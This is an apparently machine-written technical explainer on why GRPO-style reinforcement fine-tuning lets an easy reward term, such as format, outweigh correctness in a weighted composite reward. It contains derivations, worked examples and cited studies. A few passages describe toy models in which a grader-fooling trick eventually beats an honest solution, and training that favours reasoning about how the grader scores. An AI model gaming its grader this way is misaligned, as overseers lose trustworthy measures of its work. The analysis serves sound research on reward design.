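# Why reinforcement learning favours the easiest term of a weighted composite reward

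## Composite rewards and how a model learns from them

Reinforcement fine-tuning takes a language model that already writes fluent text and trains it on scores of its own output. For each prompt, the model produces several complete responses, called rollouts. A grader, which may be a short program or a second language model, gives each rollout a number, the reward. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters so that rollouts with a reward above some baseline become more likely and those below it less likely. The cycle repeats with new rollouts from the updated model.

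Reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a way to check answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning, the older alternative, needs a written answer to imitate for every prompt. Reinforcement fine-tuning therefore suits mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often easier than writing one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a model without written solutions, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some companies sell the method as a hosted service in which the customer defines the grader, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes.

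### Adding scores together

Designers usually want more than one thing from a response. A composite reward is a single score that they form by adding several component scores, each multiplied by a weight:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each component r is a term of the reward, and its coefficient w is the term's nominal weight. Many terms are yes-or-no checks worth 1 or 0; others give partial credit. DeepSeek's reward for mathematics and code had two terms of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Longer lists are common. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) has this one for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

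| Term | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 | Final answer matches the reference |
| Tag count | 0.5 | All required tags and sections are present |
| Numeric answer | 0.5 | The response contains a numeric answer |
| Format | 0.5 | The output follows the expected structure |
| Reasoning present | 0.1 | The reasoning block is not empty |
| Answer present | 0.1 | The answer block is not empty |

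A tidy response with the wrong number scores 1.7 of the 3.7 points. In the same work's programming task, passing all the test cases is worth 1.0, and the other four terms total 2.1.

The most common reason for adding such terms is that a program has to find the answer before it can check it. DeepSeek required final answers in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare them with the reference. It also rewarded the model separately for enclosing its reasoning in tags. *Think Right* (2025) uses a format term for a similar purpose, to keep the reasoning and the final answer easy to tell apart.

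Another reason to add terms is to save computing time, since every word of reasoning uses some. The responses of DeepSeek's model grew steadily longer over training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes). *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), on reasoning about video, therefore includes a length term to limit what it calls the "verbosity tax". *OmniSapiens* (2026), which trains a model to interpret social behaviour, weights the task at 0.8, format at 0.2 and a penalty on overlong responses at 0.75.

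Designers also add terms to guide learning. A model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no reward from a correctness check, so they reward something it can already do, hoping it will improve from there. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to call external software, gradually shifts the reward from format to correct calls. The maximum reward for format falls from 3 to 2 during training, while the maximum for the correct call rises from 2 to 3. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives two points for the correct option and one for the format. It gives the format point even when the answer is wrong, so that the model keeps showing its reasoning.

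Most of these extra terms take little compute to check, and the model often satisfies them in a fair share of its rollouts before training begins. A term the model already satisfies this often is an easy term, and one it rarely satisfies, such as correctness on a demanding problem, is a hard term. Whether a term is easy or hard depends on its pass rate, the fraction of rollouts that satisfy the check, and so on the model as much as on the check. A simple formatting rule is a hard term for a model that never follows it.

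### The policy gradient

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, which is the sum, over every possible response, of its probability times its reward. Nobody can compute that sum, since the number of possible responses is astronomical. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round the difficulty. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the gradient of the sum into an average over responses that the model itself produces, and a handful of samples is enough to estimate an average:

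∇J = E[ (R(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here J is the expected reward, ∇ stands for the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest, E is the average over sampled responses, and b is the baseline. This expression is the policy gradient. For each rollout, the update moves the parameters in the direction that makes that rollout more likely, in proportion to how far the reward exceeds the baseline. If the reward is below the baseline, the update moves them in the opposite direction.

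The baseline does not change the average direction of the update as long as it does not depend on the response being scored. Probabilities sum to one, so the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero, and multiplying them by a constant keeps that average at zero. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Without one, a model whose rollouts all earned between 0.8 and 1.0 would be pushed towards all of them, and only the small differences between the pushes would carry any information.

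The reward enters this formula as one number for the whole response, so the update does not depend on which term the points came from. A rollout that earned half a point for neat tags gets the same push as one that earned half a point for sound arithmetic. In the simplest methods, that push applies to every token in the response.

### The group as baseline

Earlier systems mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, trained to predict the reward. The critic is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without it. GRPO samples several rollouts for the same prompt, a group, and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout i, the number that says how strongly the update reinforces or discourages it, is

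Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of four attempts at one mathematics question, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update raises the probabilities of all tokens in the correct attempts and lowers those in the wrong ones. Because all four attempts answer the same question, comparing them accounts for its difficulty, which a critic would have to estimate.

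The full GRPO objective also limits how far one batch can move the model, and usually penalizes drift away from a reference model. Neither the limit nor the penalty treats one reward term differently from another. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much each weight counts in practice. Group sizes vary; DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question, while *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* used only four. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO tends to use more rollouts per prompt than older methods because it calculates the advantage entirely by comparing each rollout with the others for that prompt.

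### Grader noise and spread

Explanations of why one term dominates another often cite "variance", which has two easily confused meanings here.

Grader noise is the variation in the score when a grader marks the same output more than once. A program that looks for tags or compares a number with a reference answer has none, but language models acting as judges can have a great deal. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three such judges repeat the same evaluations three times under identical settings. On MT-bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports that three numerical scores for the same output agreed in 68.6% of 312 cases. Judges are more consistent on narrower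 questions. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge's repeated decisions on whether fixed responses met specific rubric items agreed 98.3% of the time.

The other meaning is spread, the standard deviation of a term's score across the rollouts in one group. For a yes-or-no term that k of G rollouts satisfy, the spread is √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 when four rollouts pass, about 0.33 when one passes, and zero when all or none do. A format check can therefore be "low-variance" in the first sense and still have the largest possible spread.

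If every rollout in a group gets the same score on a term, subtracting the group mean removes that term, whatever its weight, and the model learns nothing from it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for a single yes-or-no reward, the GRPO update for one prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between two average directions, one favouring the passing rollouts and the other the failing rollouts. They calculate from the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that in 44% of groups of eight, the rollouts would all pass or all fail. Verma describes a run on a task too hard for the model, where the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

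Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove a related theorem for rewards of any kind in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3. This standard deviation covers all the responses the model might give to the prompt, rather than one sampled group, and the constant depends on the network and the length of the response. For a prompt where the standard deviation is very small, the model therefore learns almost nothing, even if its average reward is far below the best possible. The researchers found a considerable number of such prompts in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined.

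*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO favours whichever reward has the higher variance, and its two tests illustrate the two kinds of variance. The first is a slot-machine problem with 50 arms and three rewards. All three rewards start from the same underlying value for each arm and add random noise with a standard deviation of 10, 1 or 0.1, and the second reward also subtracts a tenth of the first. This variance is grader noise, because the same arm gets a different score each time it is pulled. The second test is translation from English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. The variance here is spread, and it is larger for readability, which differs more from one sampled translation to the next.

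Both kinds of spread enlarge a term's share of the advantage, but they affect the model differently. Noise favours rollouts at random, so its effects cancel over many samples, although they can obscure the other terms in the meantime. Spread that comes from real differences in the text moves the model in the same direction each time. For example, a readability term can reward simpler words in group after group, and the effect accumulates. An easy term such as format has almost no grader noise, so spread is the quantity that matters for it.

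### A reward of nine parts correctness and one part format

A small example makes the problem concrete. A designer sets the reward to

R = 0.9 · correctness + 0.1 · format

where both terms are yes-or-no checks, and the model samples eight rollouts per prompt. The grader can read the answer whether or not the format is right, so the possible rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The proportions are realistic: Seekr, a company that offers hosted fine-tuning, gives 10% of the reward to output format by default.

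Suppose that for one prompt, one rollout is correct and well formatted, three are well formatted but wrong, and four are neither. The mean reward is 0.1625 and the standard deviation is about 0.32.

| Rollouts | Correct | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1.0 | +2.62 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0.1 | −0.20 |
| 4 | no | no | 0 | −0.51 |

In this group the weights work as the designer intended. The update strongly reinforces the one correct rollout and discourages all the others, including the three with perfect formatting.

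Designers tend to rely on weights to set the priority of each term. *Think Right* gives correctness a high weight so that it "remains the primary optimization objective". Shen and colleagues warn that auxiliary terms can displace the main one, but they attribute this danger to too large a weight. On that view, a format term worth a tenth of the total should be harmless.

The table applies only if the model has found a correct answer. If all eight rollouts are wrong, the answer term, weighted 0.9, is zero for each of them, and any reward differences within the group come from format. *Mental-R1* (2026), which trains a model to assess mental health from text, makes a similar point about its own two-term reward, where the weight on the answer matters only when the format and answer scores both vary within the group. A term's nominal weight can therefore differ from its effective weight, which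 is the share of the training signal that the term supplies. The question is how the two can differ so much that the 0.1 term determines what the model learns first.

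## Theory: why a term that is already partly satisfied improves first

A term's effective weight in the policy gradient differs from its nominal weight even without division by the group's standard deviation, because the term's contribution to the gradient also depends on its pass rate. Pass rates can differ by a factor of hundreds where weights differ by a factor of nine.

### The gradient of one term

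In a simple model of a yes-or-no term with weight w and pass rate p, one parameter θ, called a logit, controls the pass rate through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The pass rate is 50% when θ is zero, approaches 100% as θ rises, and approaches 0% as θ falls. The sigmoid is the two-option case of softmax, the function language models use to turn internal scores into probabilities.

The term adds w·p to the expected reward, and the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so

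dJ/dθ = w·p(1 − p)

Each factor corresponds to a part of the policy gradient formula. Only a fraction p of the rollouts earn the reward, and each of those moves the logit in proportion to 1 − p, the gradient of log p. Now let training follow this gradient in very small steps, an idealization known as gradient flow. The logit then changes at the rate w·p(1 − p). Converting a change in the logit into a change in the pass rate multiplies it by the slope p(1 − p) again:

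dp/dt = w·p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, the speed of improvement is roughly proportional to p². At equal weights, a term with a pass rate of 1% improves about 640 times more slowly than one at 50%. The expression is symmetrical around 50%, so a term at 99% improves just as slowly as one at 1%, but it has little left to learn.

### A race between format and correctness

The equation has an exact solution. The time a term takes to go from one pass rate to another is the difference in F(p) between them, divided by w, where

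F(p) = 2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p

We can apply this to the reward with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format, assuming that half of the model's rollouts have the right format at the start. Time is in arbitrary units, proportional to the learning rate times the number of updates.

| Term | Weight | Starting pass rate | Pass rate at time 248 | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
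| Format | 0.1 | 50% | 95% | 248 |
| Correctness | 0.9 | 1% | 99% | 148 |
| Correctness | 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.13% | 1,153 |

If correctness starts at 1%, its large weight is enough for it to reach 95% well before format does. Format still improves first. At time 100, format is at 87% and correctness is at only 7%, so anyone who stopped the run there would conclude that the model was learning format and neglecting the answers. If correctness starts at 0.1%, it has barely moved by the time format is nearly finished. It takes about 1,005 units of time to reach 1%, then only 148 more to reach 95%.

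Correctness would reach 95% at the same time as format if its starting pass rate were about 0.53%. For a term that starts out rare, the total time is roughly 1/(w·p₀), where w is the term's weight and p₀ is its starting pass rate. A term that starts out ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times the weight to improve in the same time. To reach 95% at the same time as format, correctness would need about 42 times format's weight if it started at 0.1%, and about 400 times if it started at 0.01%.

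If correctness is weighted 42 times as heavily as format and the weights still add up to 1, format gets 0.023 and correctness 0.977. Both terms then reach 95% at about time 1,060. Correctness gets there only 8% sooner than before, so nearly all of the change comes from format improving more slowly.

The calculation assumes that each term has its own logit, so learning one does not affect the other, and that the gradients are exact, as if averaged over every response the model might give. Both assumptions tend to overstate how quickly the hard term improves.

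### Vanishing gradients

The slow start comes from learning by reward and does not occur in supervised fine-tuning. When a model imitates a written answer, the gradient on the logit is w(1 − p), without the factor p, because the example is supplied no matter how rarely the model would have produced it. Correctness would then climb from 0.1% to 50% in about 9 units of time, compared with about 1,125 under the policy gradient.

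Razin and colleagues, whose 2023 theorem links the size of the gradient to the standard deviation of the reward, also compared how long reinforcement learning and supervised learning take to train. In a simplified setting with linear models, reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of 1/σ² to make the correct label the most likely one, where σ is the reward's standard deviation at the start of training. Supervised learning takes only on the order of log(1/σ). For a yes-or-no reward, σ² is proportional to p(1 − p), so 1/σ² grows like 1/p when p is small, as in the race above.

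Their experiments also tested whether reinforcement learning fails only because the model doesn't happen to sample the right answer. They used small classification tasks with so few possible labels that the researchers could compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. For some examples, they had first trained the model towards other labels, which made the correct one improbable. Reinforcement learning still failed to learn these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised learning learned them quickly. The researchers used Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients, but it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so an example that contributes almost nothing to that gradient still contributes almost nothing after rescaling.

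Raising the learning rate fails for the same reason. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone brought a small older model to a training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for randomness all produced lower rewards. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand, which raises p₀ in the equation, increased the reward to 0.54. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the examples gave most of the benefit.

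The sequel, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward's average variance to the power −1/3. The bound holds however accurately the reward ranks the responses. A perfectly accurate reward can therefore train a model more slowly than a cruder one that separates the model's likely responses more widely, and a reward that works well for one model may barely separate the likely responses of another. The theory assumes exact gradients and gradient flow, and the comparison between accurate and crude rewards also assumes a separate parameter for every possible response. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters were consistent with the theory, and in some of them training on a substitute reward gave better results than training on the true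 one. A correctness check on a hard problem is an extreme case, because it measures exactly what the designer wants but gives nearly all the model's likely responses the same score.

### What a handful of rollouts can detect

In practice, training estimates the gradient from small groups. A group of G rollouts contains both passes and failures on a term with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both passes and failures on a term is about 99% if the term's pass rate is 50%, 8% if it is 1%, and 0.8% if it is 0.1%. The model learns about the term only from these mixed groups.

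With the group mean as the baseline, the average update is (G − 1)/G times the exact gradient whatever the pass rate, so sampling does not put the hard term at a further disadvantage on average. It does make that term's updates rare and large. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 1%, about 92 groups in 100 contribute nothing to the term, and a group with a single pass moves the logit by about eleven times the exact gradient. The format term gets a modest update from nearly every group. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the first correct answer takes 1,000 rollouts on average, or 125 groups, and a short run on few prompts may end before it appears.

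In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) show how common this is. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics training set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems. When they trained it on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until one attempt succeeded by luck, and the model then learned the solution fairly quickly. The equation predicts this kind of curve, flat for a long time and then steep.

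They also tried to make such successes more frequent. They succeeded by giving the model the opening of a human-written solution on some attempts and letting it continue from there. Practice on these attempts carried over to the same problems without assistance. A bonus for randomness and a looser limit on updates towards rare successes did not make more of the hard problems solvable, and both made the model's output increasingly random.

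### Terms that share a model

In a language model, every reward term acts on the same parameters rather than on its own logit, so an update that improves one term can help or harm the others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this side effect. When an update reinforces one response, the log-probability of any other response changes, to a first approximation, by the product of the learning rate, the advantage of the reinforced response, and the dot product of the two responses' gradients. If the dot product is negative, reinforcing one response makes the other less likely.

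The effect has a longer history in reinforcement learning outside language. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied an agent with two tasks and two possible actions, where each task has a different correct action. One shared parameter shifts the agent towards the same action in both tasks, so progress on one tends to undo progress on the other. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates, then under gradient flow

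dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂)

The expression before the minus sign is the one for a single term, doubled because two parameters now contribute to each task. The expression after it is interference from the other task. J₁ falls whenever 2J₁(1 − J₁) is less than J₂(1 − J₂). If the agent already succeeds at the second task half the time, its success rate on the first will fall if it starts below about 15%.

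Weighting the terms 0.9 and 0.1 moves this threshold but does not remove it. When the hard term has the 0.9 weight, its success rate initially falls if it starts below about 1.4%. If it starts at 1%, it drops to about 0.8% before the easy term has improved enough for the interference to fade, whereas with separate logits it would have finished first.

Schaul and colleagues call such a region winner-take-all. An agent that passes through it during training typically masters one task, then stalls on a plateau because it has to start learning the other from a very low success rate. In simulations with eight conflicting tasks, the agent tended to learn the later ones one at a time, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. The plateaus disappeared when each task had its own parameters, or when the training data did not depend on the agent's current behaviour. Supervised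 learning with the same conflict between tasks had no plateaus. The researchers observed that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no visible plateaus, possibly because the tasks share useful skills or because common engineering practices happen to reduce the interference.

Qu and colleagues found evidence of the same pattern in language models. They trained a model on 256 hard problems, with or without 256 easier ones that it initially solved about 30% of the time. Adding the easier problems sped up early gains on the hard ones, but performance on the hard ones levelled off lower than with the hard problems alone. Using easier problems that the model solved 60% of the time gave worse results. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning of the hard one, while an unrelated but equally easy one slowed it substantially.

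These studies concern competing tasks or problems, whereas a composite reward scores the same response on every term. The mathematics of shared parameters still applies, but it does not determine whether learning one term helps or hinders another. Learning to close a tag need not make a model worse at algebra, and if a grader can find only tagged answers, it directly raises the measured pass rate for correctness. Schaul and colleagues recommend plotting each component separately for individual runs and looking for one that stalls while another improves, because averaging over many runs hides the plateaus.

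### When the hard term catches up

With separate logits, the hard term always catches up in the end. The saturation of the easy term does not speed it up, however. Format stops moving, and correctness continues at the pace that its own pass rate allows. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes this.)

Several recent toy models drop the assumption of separate logits and let whole behaviours compete for probability. One, from the research group Geodesic, uses a softmax over three actions. Each action's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so a common behaviour with a modest reward can grow faster than a rare one with a high reward. In one example, an honest solution earns 0.8 on average, a trick that fools the grader earns 1, and failure earns nothing. If the trick starts out rare enough, the model first learns the honest solution. With exact gradients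 and enough further training, it always switches to the trick. With small samples and large steps, the outcome after a fixed number of updates varies from run to run, depending on which behaviour appears in the first few groups.

The example is about cheating, but the same arithmetic applies whichever behaviour is desirable. If the rare behaviour is a correct answer and the common one is a neatly formatted wrong answer, the model should eventually move on to correct answers, but this may take a long time.

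Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, bound how long training takes to converge on the best reasoning pattern. They treat a response as a choice of pattern followed by an answer, where each pattern has a fixed chance of success. If the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best, training converges quickly. If the second-best pattern's success rate also exceeds the model's overall accuracy, training reinforces both patterns. When the best pattern is rare, the model can then remain in what they call an entanglement stage. Their bound on the length of this stage can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern's starting share shrinks. In their example of a slow case, the best pattern has a starting probability of only 5%. They saw both fast and slow runs when training a model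 on long arithmetic expressions, depending on the supervised data it had learned from beforehand. The slow runs did converge eventually.

The fixed success rates are a strong assumption, since models also get better at the approaches they practise. *Physics of RL* (2026) includes this improvement and models when training will favour a general habit, reasoning about how the grader awards points, over skills specific to each task. Skill at each approach improves in proportion to how often the AI uses it. A rare approach with an initial advantage can therefore lose if the common approach improves fast enough to close the gap first. The post also models transfer between tasks, and a habit that transfers well can overcome a lower starting probability when training covers more kinds of task. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic and presents the model as a source of hypotheses,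 which it proposes experiments to test.

If transfer works this way, format has a further advantage that the race leaves out. A format rule is usually the same for every prompt, so each update that reinforces it on one prompt also helps on all the others. Correct solutions differ from problem to problem, and finding one may do little to help find the next.

Early gains can also reduce the variety that the hard term needs. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness alone. On the Minerva benchmark, their 7-billion-parameter model went from 11.6% to 29.4% correct on a single attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. A model from the same family initially solved problems either by writing code or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words did better on the training problems, and the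 model gradually abandoned code, although code had been more accurate on Minerva. On another benchmark, however, the 7-billion-parameter model could solve slightly more problems after training, even with many attempts.

With a composite reward, the model risks settling into one tidy style of response before it has found many correct answers. By the 1/(w·p₀) rule, if the correctness pass rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the remaining time grows a hundredfold. If it falls to practically zero, no later group will contain a correct answer to reinforce.

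Finally, the terms may conflict. Suppose a strict format leaves too little room to reason, so that well-formatted responses are always wrong and earn 0.1. Responses that ignore the format are correct with probability s, and earn 0.9·s on average. Ignoring the format earns more only if s is above 1/9, or about 11%. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time when it reasons freely, the exact gradient favours well-formatted wrong answers. More training then makes free reasoning rarer, so the model gets less of the practice that might have raised its success rate above 11%.

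## Theory: how group normalization changes the weights

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Neither step changes the ratio between the terms within a group, but the division changes how much each group counts. In a group where only format varies, the division cancels format's weight. A model that fails most of its problems produces many such groups, so a term that makes up a tenth of the reward can supply most of the training signal.

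### Weight times spread

For a reward with two terms, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = [ w₁(r₁ᵢ − r̄₁) + w₂(r₂ᵢ − r̄₂) ] / σ

where r̄ is a term's mean score in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the total reward. One measure of a term's influence is its advantage gap, the extra advantage a rollout gets for satisfying the term when its other scores stay the same. For a yes-or-no term, the gap is w/σ. Another measure is the correlation between the term's score and the advantage across the group. It also picks up cases where rollouts that satisfy the term do well for some other reason.

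Ichihara and colleagues derive the correlation for a sum of rewards. With the weights written out, their result is

Corr(rₖ, A) = (wₖ²sₖ² + Xₖ) / (σ · wₖsₖ)

where sₖ is the spread of term k and Xₖ is the sum of its covariances with the other terms, all multiplied by their weights. If the terms are uncorrelated, Xₖ is zero and the correlation is wₖsₖ/σ. A term's influence is then proportional to its weight times its spread. In one of their simulations, two rewards have equal weights and spreads of 1 and 5, which gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98.

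The covariance can matter more than the term's own weight. In the example group from the first section, one rollout was correct and well formatted, three were well formatted but wrong, and four were neither. Format's correlation with the advantage is 0.51, whereas its weight and spread alone would give 0.16. The correlation is higher because the only correct answer was also well formatted, so the large advantage it gets for being correct also reinforces its formatting. On average, the well-formatted rollouts have an advantage 1.02 higher than the others, and only 0.31 of this comes from the format term. If correct answers tended to be badly formatted, the covariance would be negative and training could discourage the format.

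### One divisor for the whole group

The divisor σ is the same for every term and every rollout in the group, so a term with nine times the weight of another has an advantage gap nine times as large, with or without the division. Ichihara and colleagues obtain the same correlations for Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the mean but does not divide by σ. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that replacing the divisor with another positive number leaves the direction of each group's reward gradient unchanged. The replacement can still change how much that group contributes to the batch.

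Two groups of eight rollouts show how large this change can be. The reward is again 0.9 for correctness plus 0.1 for format, and six rollouts in each group are well formatted. The all-wrong group has no correct answers, and the half-right group has four, with format independent of correctness. Standard deviations below are population standard deviations, which divide by the number of rollouts, G, not G − 1.

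| Group | Rollouts | Correct | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-wrong | 6 | no | yes | 0.1 | +0.58 |
| All-wrong | 2 | no | no | 0 | −1.73 |
| Half-right | 3 | yes | yes | 1.0 | +1.05 |
| Half-right | 1 | yes | no | 0.9 | +0.83 |
| Half-right | 3 | no | yes | 0.1 | −0.94 |
| Half-right | 1 | no | no | 0 | −1.16 |

In the half-right group, the advantage gap is 1.99 for correctness and 0.22 for format, which matches the nine-to-one ratio the designer asked for. In the all-wrong group, the format gap is 2.31, more than ten times as large as in the half-right group.

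The squared advantages add up to 8 in both groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the general rule that every group whose rewards vary at all has the same total of squared advantages. (The total is G − 1 if the trainer uses the sample standard deviation, which multiplies every advantage in a group of eight by 0.94 and leaves the ratios unchanged.) Without division by the standard deviation, the totals would be 0.015 for the all-wrong group and 1.635 for the half-right group, about 109 times as much. The division therefore gives a group whose answers differ only in their tags the same total as a group with both right and wrong answers.

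When correctness is the only term, the same property helps with hard problems. Bay and Yearick show that the size of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division, and to its square without it. A group with one success in eight therefore counts for 66% as much as an evenly split group with the division, but only 44% as much without it. They estimate that on the Big-Math problems the division raises the share of the gradient that comes from prompts with extreme solve rates from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each with its own logit, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. With a composite reward, problems start when a second term varies within all-wrong groups, because the division magnifies that variation.

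### When only one term varies

If every rollout in a group has the same correctness score, the only variation comes from format. The deviation from the mean is w(f − f̄), where f is the format score, and the standard deviation is w·s. The advantage is

A = w(f − f̄) / (w·s) = (f − f̄) / s

and the weight has cancelled. In the all-wrong group, the spread of format is 0.433, so the gap is 1/0.433, or 2.31, whatever the format weight.

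In practice, trainers add a small constant ε to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not quite exact. To halve the gap, the designer would have to cut the format weight to about 0.0000023 with an ε of 0.000001, or to about 0.00023 with an ε of 0.0001.

In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) show when the coefficient cancels for a bonus they add to a training method that has no reference answers. A response earns 1 if it agrees with the majority answer and −1 if it does not. The bonus can change the reward of an agreeing response by at most 0.05, so it can never lift a minority answer above a majority one. But when all the responses agree, only the bonus varies, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels its coefficient and scales the bonus up to unit standard deviation. When some responses disagree, the coefficient generally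 does not cancel.

In their case, the main term is constant because every response passes. Correctness can also become constant once a model has mastered a problem. A small length penalty therefore has its full effect on problems the model always solves, where it can do little harm, and on problems it never solves. Adding a format term could thus affect the 44% of groups of eight that, by Bay and Yearick's estimate, would otherwise provide no training signal. Each of these groups trains the model on format alone if at least one rollout differs in format from the rest. Filtering may not remove them. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero, but a filter on the total reward keeps an all-wrong group with one missing tag because its standard deviation is nonzero.

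Wang (2026) tested the cancellation directly in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The models acted as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They received a reward of 10 for completing a task and a small bonus at each step, based on how much better they predicted their next observation than the one before. With bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the magnified advantages reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend across the tenfold range. All three models ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Removing only the division brought the success rate back to the level of training without the bonus.

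These advantages are much larger than any in the groups of eight above. When advantages are calculated with the population standard deviation, the largest possible advantage in a group of G scores is √(G − 1), or 2.65 for eight. Wang's trainer compared individual steps rather than whole attempts, so a group could contain up to 200 scores, which raised the limit to about 14. Agent training of this kind can therefore magnify a small term much more than training on single answers.

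Wang also states that the bonus coefficient cancels only if the bonus supplies nearly all of the spread that remains when every attempt fails. The models were also penalized for invalid actions, and that penalty still varied in such groups. If the penalty supplies nearly all of the spread, the advantages follow the penalty, and the bonus coefficient again has no effect. The coefficient matters only when the two contribute similar amounts of spread. Likewise, in the six-term reward for grade-school mathematics described earlier, a group with no correct answers can still vary in up to five other terms. The weights of those terms relative to one another still matter, but the 2.0 points for correctness have no effect, and the division enlarges the differences in the other terms until they make up the full spread of the advantages.

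### Averaging over the batch

Suppose nine prompts in ten are too hard for the model and produce groups like the all-wrong one, while the tenth produces a half-right group. Correctness does not vary in the all-wrong groups, so its gap there is zero. The average format gap is then 0.9 × 2.31 + 0.1 × 0.22, or about 2.10, and the average correctness gap is 0.1 × 1.99, or about 0.20. The average gap for format is therefore about 10.5 times the gap for correctness, even though format's nominal weight is one ninth as large.

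A gap measures the advantage of satisfying a term, but how much the model changes also depends on how many rollouts pass and how many fail. In the simple model with a separate logit for each term, the average push on a term's logit is its gap times the square of its spread. By this measure, the effective weights are 89% for format and 11% for correctness, almost the reverse of the nominal 10% and 90%.

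The division causes only part of the reversal. If the trainer subtracted the mean without dividing, the effective weights would already be 45% for format and 55% for correctness, because nine groups in ten contain no information about correctness. This shortage of informative groups shifts the ratio between the terms by a factor of 7.5, and the division shifts it by a further factor of 9.5. Both figures depend on the assumption that 90% of groups contain only wrong answers.

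Reducing the format weight hardly helps. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 and raising the correctness weight to 0.99 lowers the average format gap only from 2.10 to 2.08. With the plain policy gradient of the previous section, the same change would have made the model learn format ten times more slowly. Under GRPO, it matters only in the half-right groups, where format already had little influence.

Larger groups help because they are more likely to contain a correct answer. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, every answer is wrong in 66% of groups of eight, 44% of groups of 16, and about 4% of groups of 64. Better formatting eventually helps too, but slowly. When 95% of rollouts are well formatted, about a third of groups of eight still contain at least one that is not. If every answer in such a group is also wrong, its whole training signal comes from format.

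Once format is fully saturated, the all-wrong groups contribute no gradient, and correctness is the only term left. Under group normalization, unlike under the plain policy gradient, the hard term's influence can then grow sharply if its nominal weight is small. If the weights were reversed, with 0.9 for format and 0.1 for correctness, the correctness gap in the half-right group would rise from 0.25 while format still varied to 2.00 after it saturated. With the original weights, it rises only from 1.99 to 2.00.

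### Distinctions that the advantage loses

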